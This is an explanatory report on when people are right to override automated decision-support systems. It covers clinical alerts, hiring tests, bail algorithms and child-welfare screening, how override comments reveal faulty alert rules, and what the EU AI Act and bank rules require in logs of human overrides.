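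The study had no comparison with patients whose doctors followed the alert. Many of the alerts concerned haloperidol, which doctors give to severely agitated patients. Cancelling it might have lowered a patient's risk of heart problems but made the patient more likely to pull out a breathing tube. The injury rates include only the harm from giving the drug, so they can't show which choice was better.

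### Scans ordered against advice

Decisions about tests should be easier to judge, because a scan either finds the disease or doesn't. *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department When Providers Override* (2017) covers 2,993 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The software gave each patient a risk score. If the score was low, it recommended a blood test called D-dimer before a scan, because a low-risk patient with a normal result is very unlikely to have a clot.

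Doctors overrode this advice for 589 scans, and 25 of those (4.2%) found a clot. When doctors followed the advice, 270 of 2,404 scans (11.2%) found one. After adjusting for differences in patients' risk, the odds of finding a clot were about half as high when doctors overrode the advice.

Following the software's advice would probably have led doctors to most of the 25 clots they found after overriding it. The software had recommended a blood test, which would probably have been abnormal for most of these patients and led to a scan anyway. In 563 of the 589 overrides, the doctor skipped the blood test and ordered a scan, and all 25 clots were in this group. In the other 26, the doctor ordered a scan despite a normal blood test, and none of those scans found a clot.

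The low yield suggests many of the overrides led to unnecessary scans. According to Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding*, the researchers thought stronger measures might be needed, since doctors could ignore the advice. However, the study includes only patients who had a scan. It leaves out those who went home after a normal blood test, so it can't show how many clots doctors missed by following the advice.

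The gap was smaller among patients already in hospital. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* reports that scans found a clot 14.2% of the time when doctors overrode similar advice and 18.3% when they followed it. Scans ordered by override in this study found clots more often than scans that followed the advice in the emergency department study. That doesn't mean these doctors had better judgment, because the rate depends heavily on how many patients have clots in the first place.

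Clinical hunches may be worth more than the emergency department figures suggest. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* covers 1,566 emergency patients who had a scan for blood clots. The scans found clots in 15% of patients whose doctors had recorded neither a risk score nor a D-dimer test, compared with 19% when doctors followed the risk score and 11% when they bypassed it. The researchers calculated the scores later from patient records, so a doctor who used a risk score without recording it would count as acting on a hunch.

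### The outcome nobody sees

Each of these studies lacks the result of the choice that the person didn't make. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses standard statistical notation to describe this problem. Let Y(1) be how well things turn out if the decision-maker acts, for example by giving a drug, and Y(0) how well they turn out otherwise. If the machine advises against the drug and the doctor gives it anyway, the override improved the outcome if Y(1) is greater than Y(0). The doctor can only do one or the other, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

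The missing outcomes aren't a random sample. If a judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing, the court will learn whether the defendant commits a crime before trial, but if the judge jails a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, the court won't learn what the defendant would have done. Comparing released defendants with one another doesn't solve this, because judges base their release decisions partly on information that isn't in the data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

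### Recruiters who hired against a test

Hiring provides part of the missing comparison, because a rejected applicant sometimes gets the job later. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that filled similar low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The researchers mainly measured how long hires stayed, because the first weeks were paid training and half of those who had left did so within 99 days.

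The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. A manager with few green applicants has less opportunity to make exceptions, so they divided the count by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average.

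Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations had worse hires, which suggests that they sometimes made exceptions without having any useful information that the test missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Introducing the test also lengthened job tenure much less at locations where managers often made exceptions.

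Hoffman and colleagues then looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Among these, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

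The managers may have cared about something other than how long people stayed. But at firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions led to more productive hires.

A bigger weakness is that the data show hires, not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging over many hiring rounds and adjusting for local job markets, but they couldn't remove it. The results also describe exceptions on average, so a manager who rarely overrules the test, and only with strong evidence, may still be right to do so.

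### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The data came from one American city and started in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most of their overrides were no better than random, much like Clinician B's.

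To reach that result, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. One common approach uses courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of them misbehave. A lenient judge releases 80, and 12 misbehave. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, the extra 20 releases account for the extra 6 cases of misbehaviour. So about 30% of the defendants only the lenient judge would release would misbehave if released, even though the strict judge's records contain no outcomes for them.

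This method provides no information about defendants whom every judge jails, so researchers have to make further assumptions about them. It also fails if the judges disagree about which defendants are dangerous, and not just about how much danger to accept.

The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. These judges were also less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A court that banned overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes, but it would also lose the improvements these judges make.

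Judges under more scrutiny don't seem to get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial changed little, so this is another case where a lower override rate didn't clearly improve results.

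### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test directly whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk of the child being removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

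Officials later discovered that the software had used some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all labels. Their override rate for correct labels must have been below 34%, so their discrimination was more than 0.09. That is modest, but they achieved it even though overriding required a supervisor's agreement.

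Call workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families also offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the call workers had picked out families with greater needs, although the decision to offer services was also a professional's judgment and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

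The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. Someone who forms a view from these sources and gives the score only some weight will depart from it more often when it is wrong, even without noticing the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and note that people hired afterwards might not do as well.

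In this study, a score was "wrong" only if it differed from what the model should have produced. The term doesn't cover cases where the model worked properly but misjudged the child's risk. Those are probably harder to spot, because the worker can't find the mistake by checking the family's records.

### Who overrides well?

The better overriders in these studies had relevant information that the machine lacked or had got wrong. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the correct records, and the best judges used facts that weren't in the algorithm. A forecaster who knows about a planned sales promotion is in a similar position. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study also had their own information, from interviews and résumés, but many seem to have given it too much weight.

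Having extra information is therefore not enough. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks.

McLaughlin and Spiess tried to design advice that would avoid this. In an online experiment, they asked people to make 25 hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow it mainly when they were unsure. People who used it did better than either people or the best algorithm working alone. The task was hypothetical, but the results show that how often people are right to override depends partly on when the machine offers advice.

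### How to measure discrimination

A hospital can estimate discrimination by reviewing samples of accepted and overridden alerts. Suppose it reviews 100 of Clinician B's 900 overrides and finds that 10 of the alerts were right. It also reviews 50 of B's 100 accepted alerts and finds that 5 were right. Scaling up gives 90 right alerts among the overrides and 10 among the acceptances, so B overrode 90% of the right alerts. The same calculation shows that B overrode 90% of the wrong alerts, so the discrimination is 0.

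The estimate depends on small numbers, and it would have been 0.06 if the reviewers had found 8 right alerts among the acceptances instead of 5. The hospital also needs to check, as Park and colleagues did, for orders that doctors deleted and re-entered. Neither sample includes dangerous prescriptions for which the software gave no alert, so a hospital that wants to measure this kind of automation bias would also have to review some orders without alerts.

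Reviewers' verdicts are still opinions. A hospital can get stronger evidence by asking one or more other clinicians to make the same decision from the original record, without seeing the alert or what the first clinician did. If several independently choose the drug that the software warned against, the override was probably defensible, though they could all share the same mistaken habit. If they choose differently, the override may still have been right, because the first clinician may have learned something at the bedside that isn't in the record.

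Researchers can learn whether an alert helps patients overall by showing it for a random selection of orders and withholding it for the rest. But this experiment reveals little about overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation may move people towards the recommended choice but never away from it. Under this assumption, randomizing the recommendation changes the outcome only in cases where it changes the decision. A doctor who would prescribe the drug with or without the alert makes the same choice in both groups, so researchers never learn what would have happened if that doctor had complied.

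To measure the value of overrides, researchers would have to randomize whether they take effect. Suppose that in 200 cases a recruiter wants to override a test's recommendation about who should get the last of several identical jobs. The firm could draw lots, hiring the recruiter's choice in about half the cases and the test's choice in the rest. If the recruiter's choices stay longer on average, the overrides are useful. A hospital couldn't ethically do this with a prescription that one side considers dangerous, but it might be able to when both options are accepted treatments.

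Even then, the result is an average over many overrides, so it can show that a recruiter's overrides tend to help but not whether a particular one did.

### Do better reasons go with better decisions?

A justification requirement would be more useful if the stated reason helped identify which overrides to review. Cho and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, because prescribers had to choose from a short list of reasons and reviewers then judged whether each override was appropriate.

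| Stated reason | Appropriate overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence supports this therapy | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Advice from a consultant | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Patient has tolerated this drug in the past | 58 of 180 | 32% |
| Other, with no explanation | 7 of 47 | 15% |

Overrides with no explanation were about half as likely to be appropriate as the rest. Prescribers most often cited past tolerance, but they gave this reason for 78% of the appropriate overrides and 69% of the inappropriate ones, so it is only weak evidence that an override was appropriate.

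Even the poor result for "other" is weaker evidence than it looks. The 250 overrides came from only 30 prescribers, so a few people's habits could account for much of the difference. The reviewers also saw the stated reason and searched the record for evidence to support it. An unexplained "other" gave them nothing specific to look for, unlike "patient has tolerated this drug", so an equally good decision may have been less likely to pass review if the prescriber hadn't explained it.

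"Inaccurate warning" is a more specific reason, and its value as evidence seems to depend on the type of alert. In the intensive care study of overrides with that reason, reviewers judged 40 of 48 allergy overrides (83%) and 21 of 30 dose overrides (70%) appropriate. Another team, apparently in the same units, reviewed overrides regardless of the stated reason and judged 83% of allergy overrides and 44% of dose overrides appropriate. This suggests that the stated reason was informative for dose alerts but not for allergy alerts. However, the two teams selected different alerts and used different criteria, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

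Slight and colleagues checked for kept promises only among overrides already judged appropriate, so their results can't show whether prescribers who keep their promises also make better decisions. Staff physicians, despite their experience, were less likely than other prescribers to do what they had said they would.

No study here scored the quality of the reason and the decision independently. Researchers could give one panel only the typed reasons and ask how specific and convincing each one is. A second panel would see the patient's record as it stood at the time, without the reason, and judge whether the override was right. If the first panel's scores predicted the second panel's verdicts for the same type of alert, hospitals would have grounds for treating a weak reason as a warning sign. The researchers would also need to compare each clinician's overrides with one another, because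 differences between clinicians in writing ability and medical judgment could otherwise hide the connection.

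## Using override comments to find faults in the automation

It is hard to judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert, because experts disagree and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Checking whether the alert was faulty is often easier. An analyst can compare it with the patient's record and the rule in the software, and can use the override comment to work out where to look.

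*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert for anaesthetists. It was meant to appear if a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. One user overrode it and typed that the patient "already received beta blocker". The hospital's software team checked the record and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker that was missing from the list of drugs the alert looked for. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

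The user stated a fact about the patient that contradicted the alert, and the team could check that fact in a few minutes. The user didn't explain the fault and probably didn't know what it was.

### From a comment to a repair

Rubins and colleagues work at two large American health systems, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville, where staff review override comments daily. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, describe a way of filtering out empty comments at Vanderbilt. Put together, the process looks like this:

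1. Every night, a program collects the comments that users typed the day before.
2. It removes entries with nothing to read. Liu and colleagues dropped blanks, single characters, "n/a" and "ok". Rubins and colleagues also screen out likely passwords, which some users type because they mistake the comment box for a password field.
3. It highlights comments with words or punctuation that suggest annoyance or a mistake in the alert.
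4. An analyst opens the patient's record to see whether the user was right, then examines the alert's logic to find out why it fired.
5. The team repairs the fault, which may be in the rule, a list of drugs, the wording or the choice of who sees the alert.
6. Someone writes back to the user to explain what the team found.
7. The team watches the firing rate to see what the repair did.

At Mass General Brigham, the team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another half hour checking patients' records. Replying to users adds work, but Rubins and colleagues say users are often grateful and mention other problems with the software. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may write more useful comments if they expect someone to act on them, though neither team tested this.

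A repair can improve an alert without making it fire less often. One of the two systems introduced eight alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and users kept objecting that their patients weren't septic. The team decided the main problem was that the alerts didn't show why they had fired, so it added each patient's risk factors, vital signs and test results to the text. Clinicians told the team that the revised alerts were better, though they fired as often as before.

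### Cranky comments

The idea of searching comments for faults arose by chance, when a student researcher reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston (later Mass General Brigham) noticed that some comments were angry. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, then tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts systematically.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 of the organisation's alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. For each of those 120, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusions. The reviewers classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and as working but improvable if it had followed its logic but the logic left out something important in a patient's chart.

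The team examined 120 rules and found 62 broken, 13 improvable and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules were 62.5% of those examined and 26% of all 282 active rules. The paper's headline figure is the 26%, which is a minimum because nobody investigated the other 162 rules. Both percentages are shares of rules, not of individual alerts. The team classed a rule as broken if it misfired even once, so some broken rules may have been right most of the time.

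Three of the faulty rules show how ordinary the causes were:

- One warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning that the blood cells in the sample had burst, where the software expected a number. After the repair, the alert appeared 474 times a week instead of 977.
- Another recommended beta blockers for heart disease, but it too failed to recognise carvedilol, which the drug database put in a separate class. One user typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another typed "you are stupid".
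- A third called for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. It also fired for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the tests. The repair made no significant difference to the firing rate, probably because few patients were using the drops.

Aaron and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. The first ranked rules by how often users commented on them. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that matched a list of words, phrases and punctuation suggesting frustration or a broken alert. The third used a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learns which words are more common in one group of texts than in another. A researcher trained it by labelling ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not.

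The table shows how many of the top 20 rules in each ranking were faulty. It also gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a faulty rule above a sound one.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How often users commented | 8 | 0.487 |
| Word list | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |
| Expected from a random order | About 12 | 0.5 |

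The number of comments did not help identify faults, probably because people also use the comment box to record ordinary clinical details. The text of the comments was more informative. The classifier performed only slightly better than the word list, although it took much more work to prepare. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the organisation decided its staff could read all of them. It dropped the classifier and used the word list to highlight comments in a daily email.

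These scores may be too high. The researchers decided which rules were faulty by following up comments, so they would have counted a seriously faulty rule as sound if it had no informative comments. They also refined the word list using the same organisation's comments, and the list might do worse in a hospital where people word their complaints differently.

### Why one good comment can be enough

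Most comments in a log can be useless without making the log useless for finding faults. Suppose a fault causes n false alerts, and each has a probability p of producing a comment that points to the fault. If users comment independently, the chance of getting at least one such comment is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The digoxin alert appeared about 500 fewer times a week after its repair, so about 500 alerts a week had probably been false. If only one false alert in 1,000 produced a useful comment, the team would have had about a 40% chance of receiving one in the first week and a 95% chance within six weeks.

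Boilerplate doesn't change those odds, because the useful comment would still be there even if everyone else typed "x". The analyst would just have more entries to skip. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues found that 68% of typed entries were meaningless, but that still left more than 4,000 for an analyst to read.

The software applied the same incomplete drug list to every patient, so an analyst who understands one false alert may be able to prevent thousands. The log would be a poor guide to the people who wrote it, however, because each made a separate decision, and one user's comment about carvedilol doesn't show how carefully the others considered their patients.

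An override comment is useful if it makes someone check the patient's record and the alert's logic, which provide the evidence of a fault. The comment can therefore be unusual, rude or even wrong. Analysts lose some time when they check a mistaken comment, but mistaken reasons would make a study of doctors' motives less accurate.

This reasoning holds only if the fault affects many people. If a rule misfires only for patients with a rare condition, and does so ten times a year, the same one-in-1,000 rate gives a 1% chance of a useful comment in a year.

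### Comments and the feedback button

Many override comments are not about the alert, so both health systems that Rubins and colleagues describe also put small smiling, neutral and frowning faces on their alerts. Clicking a face opens a window where the user can type feedback, which goes straight to the software team.

Between January 2019 and June 2022, the two systems' alerts fired 47.5 million times. Users typed 623,270 override comments (one for every 76 alerts) but submitted only 2,639 comments through the button (one for every 18,000). These figures exclude drug-interaction alerts and other medication warnings, for which the hospitals hadn't yet set up the same tools.

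Rubins and colleagues randomly selected 100 comments from each source and sorted them by hand. The table shows the combined results, which add up to slightly more than 100%.

| What the comment was about | Share |
|---|---|
| A clinical exception or another reason for overriding | 22% |
| The alert fired when it shouldn't have | 19% |
| The alert went to the wrong person | 14% |
| The software couldn't read the relevant information, such as a verbal agreement | 12% |
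| Agreement, or information that the alert had asked for | 10% |
| General frustration with alerts | 8% |
| A misunderstanding of the alert or what to do about it | 6% |
| A suggestion for a clearer display | 6% |
| Appreciation | 5% |

Rubins and colleagues say comments sent through the button are more often about changes the alert needs, which makes sense because the button is labelled as feedback. They don't give separate figures for the two sources, so the table can't show how large the difference is.

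The button is also faster than override comments. Staff at one of the systems temporarily set an alert for anaesthetists to fire for every adult, so that they could more easily take a screenshot for a document about it. Someone then released that version by accident. Complaints arrived through the button within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Override comments would not have reached the team until the next day.

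Neither team could use a face without a comment, because nobody could tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole records system. Ratings on a numerical scale have similar problems. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts* describes a feedback tool that covered about 400 alerts and had collected 1,956 responses by late March 2025. The most common rating was 1 out of 5, and 43% of the responses had no rating. If people mostly respond when they are annoyed, nearly every alert will get a low score, and the scores won't show which alerts are faulty.

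A hospital can reasonably keep both the button and the override box. The button gives the team a quick, clear warning, and the box collects facts from people who would never stop to file a complaint.

### Can a language model read the comments?

Users at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could summarise them. They took up to 500 comments on each of eight alerts, 3,919 in all. Two physicians and GPT-4 each summarised the comments on every alert. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

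GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7 for the physicians'. The scores for clarity, accuracy and usefulness were almost the same. The difference in usefulness, 4.0 against 3.9, narrowly missed the researchers' own threshold for significance, although the paper's abstract also describes GPT-4's summaries as significantly more useful.

The physicians sometimes overlooked or misread a theme. One alert recommended treatment to prevent blood clots, and several users had overridden it because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. GPT-4 grouped these comments correctly. One physician left them out, and the other took "ambulatory" to mean the patient was in an outpatient clinic.

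But a good summary may not help much in finding faults. One of GPT-4's categories was "specific medical circumstances", which gives an analyst nothing to repair. A physician who summarized the comments on another alert reported that the recommended time for a blood-clotting test was wrong, which an analyst could check immediately. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 for the "key reasons" for not accepting the alert, and a model that follows this instruction may leave out a reason that only one person gave. The comment that revealed the missing carvedilol could have been left out this way. To find faults, it would be better to ask the model to list every comment that contradicts the alert's information about the patient, however rare.

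Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) later used a newer model for a related task in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*. They studied 778 entries from a Stanford alert about patients who might be getting worse. Doctors and nurses had typed them in a box labelled "Other" to explain why the patient was deteriorating or what they were doing about it, so the entries were not strictly override comments. The researchers excluded 153 as uninformative and a few more that fitted neither group.

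GPT-5 and a human coder then sorted the remaining 560 into categories. They agreed on 82% of the reasons for deterioration (kappa 0.76) and 83% of the actions (kappa 0.78). In an early test on the actions, kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.73 when the researchers told the model to act as an expert in coding clinical comments and described the hospital setting. Giving the model a spreadsheet instead of pasted text lowered agreement sharply.

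Before the full run, the researchers had the model and the human coder discuss their disagreements on a fifth of the comments, and both refined their reasoning. The full run included those comments, so the final agreement may be slightly too high.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17 at late-2023 prices. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but neither study tested whether model-written summaries help people repair alerts. Aaron and colleagues' 120 classified rules would make a good test set, because researchers could give a model the comments and count how many of the 75 faulty rules it found.

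### Screening by counts

Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts by counting overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them had been stable, and three had risen sharply.

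The team showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, analysts and managers. The paper describes the eight stable alerts as malfunctioning, but the panel's comments suggest that "malfunctioning" covers several problems. Four of the alerts existed mainly to meet regulatory requirements. Others appeared at the wrong moment, such as one that fired if a physician opened the list of a patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Aaron and colleagues' test for a broken rule was whether it had departed from its programmed logic, and these problems don't show that any of the alerts had.

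One of the three rising alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The counts didn't explain the increase, and technical staff found no error in the logic and no recent change to the software. Interviews suggested that overrides rose because the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses, who thought that checking isolation precautions was the infection control staff's job. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

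Machine learning can narrow the search for faults. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes another study led by Liu, in which a model learned to predict when users would dismiss an alert. The researchers turned its predictions into suggested exceptions, such as not recommending breast cancer screening for hospice patients. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made themselves, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. These 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

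That is a large saving, but only about one suggestion in 18 passed either test. A pattern of dismissals may reflect a fault in the alert, a staffing problem or a bad habit, so someone still has to decide whether each exception is safe. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes training clinical models on the overrides themselves, which could build bad habits into the models.

### Annoyance and error

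An angry comment may be about a correct alert. Rubins and colleagues' sample includes the comment "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP.", which could refer to an alert that is wrong about the patient or to a correct one that has appeared six times that morning. A search for signs of frustration will find both kinds of comment. The comments on Samal and colleagues' blood-pressure alert also mixed disagreement with complaints about the interruption.

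Checking the patient's record helps the team tell whether an angry override comment points to an error in the alert. If the alert was wrong about the patient, the team should look for a fault in the logic or the data. If it was right, the team may need to show it later, less often or to someone else. A team that treats every angry comment as evidence of an error could switch off an alert that protects patients.

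Calm comments are also easy to overlook. A search for anger alone could have missed the comment that led to the 97% fall, "Already received beta blocker", because it contains no insult or exclamation mark.

### Faults that leave no comments

People who have stopped reading an alert won't report that it is wrong. If the rate of useful comments on the digoxin alert had been one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the chance of receiving one within six weeks would have been 26% instead of 95%. The worst alerts may therefore receive fewer comments as users give up on them, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that an alert works.

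People also don't override wrong advice that they believe, so override comments don't reveal it. The medical students who dropped a safe drug because of a false alert believed the alert, so they had no complaint to record.

Override comments are least useful for finding alerts that fail to appear. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults in which software ignored how a patient takes a drug. Override comments exposed three of them, all of which caused false alerts. At several organisations, the list of beta blockers wrongly included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma. The software therefore treated heart patients using the drops as if they were already on a beta blocker and didn't recommend one, so there was no alert to comment on. A drug missing from the same kind of list had caused false alerts,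 which drew angry comments.

Staff found another of the nine faults by luck. An alert recommended help for smokers who weren't taking medication to quit. It stopped appearing for people using a new nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contains varenicline, which is also sold as a pill for quitting smoking. One of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the hospital's drug lists.

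*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) also concluded that it is particularly hard to detect when an alert fails to fire. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*, the team found the first of four malfunctions at a Boston hospital by chance during a demonstration, and the other three by reviewing the firing records of all 201 alerts. One alert, which recommended thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system.

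Monitoring firing rates can catch some of these failures. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked for unusual changes in the rates of 226 alert rules, both by eye and with statistical tests. But a rule that has been wrong since its first day may fire at a steady rate. Override comments can expose such a rule if it fires too often. If it has always fired too rarely, a hospital needs another check, such as running the rule on test patients who should trigger it, or searching the rule's drug lists for eye drops and creams that don't belong there.

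## Override records in the oversight of AI systems

Hospitals choose whether to read their override comments, but some organisations must by law keep records of how people and automated systems work together. EU law requires banks to document when staff overrule a credit rating and to check how the loan turned out. The EU's AI Act will also require logs from many AI systems, but neither law explicitly requires people to say why they overruled a system.

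### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The European Commission's online guide gives the text of each article, and three are most relevant to overrides.

*Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stop it safely, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular case. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require overseers to explain an override, though an employer could add a field for reasons.

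*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. An override could easily count as such an event, but the article doesn't mention overrides. The appliedAI Institute's guide to the article, *Record-keeping*, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

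A log could contain every recommendation without recording what people did with them. A recruiter might read a ranking of applicants in one program and send the interview invitations from another. Unless someone connects the two, the first program has no record of whether the recruiter followed the ranking.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a police database. The log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Under Article 14, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

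This rule adds work when people accept the machine's advice, unlike hospital prompts, which add work when people reject it. But the log's minimum contents don't include what the two people concluded, so a log could show that two officers checked a face without showing whether they agreed that it matched, or why.

*Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a matching rule for developers.

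Six months is often too short to find out whether an override was right. A borrower may default in the third year of a loan, and someone a recruiter selected may leave after nine months. An organisation can keep its logs for longer if the purpose justifies it, but data protection law may limit how long it can store personal details.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing a system. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Records of abnormal behaviour would miss routine disagreements, in which a person rejects the advice of a system that is working as designed.

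None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

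The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Later standards could still add detail on what a log should contain.

### How banks check their overrides

The bank rule covers banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against possible losses. The model puts each borrower in a grade, and each grade has an estimated chance of default. Staff can sometimes overrule the model. Moving a borrower to a better grade usually lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a motive to grade borrowers generously.

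Article 172 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires these banks to set out when staff may override the model and who can approve overrides. They must document the overrides and the people responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans and other exposures performed, including the results of each person's overrides.

Suppose a model puts 200 companies in a grade where 4% default within a year, and credit officers move all of them to a grade where 2% default. About eight companies should default if the model was right, and about four if the officers were right. If nine default, the bank has good reason to doubt the upgrades, even if the officers' explanations sounded convincing.

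This kind of check also helps an officer whose knowledge of a borrower is hard to write down, because a long run of repaid loans would support the officer's judgment.

Judging one person takes many overrides, however. An officer who upgrades 20 of these companies has a 67% chance of seeing no defaults if the upgrades are right, and a 44% chance if the model is right. A clean record over one year is therefore very weak evidence of the officer's judgment.

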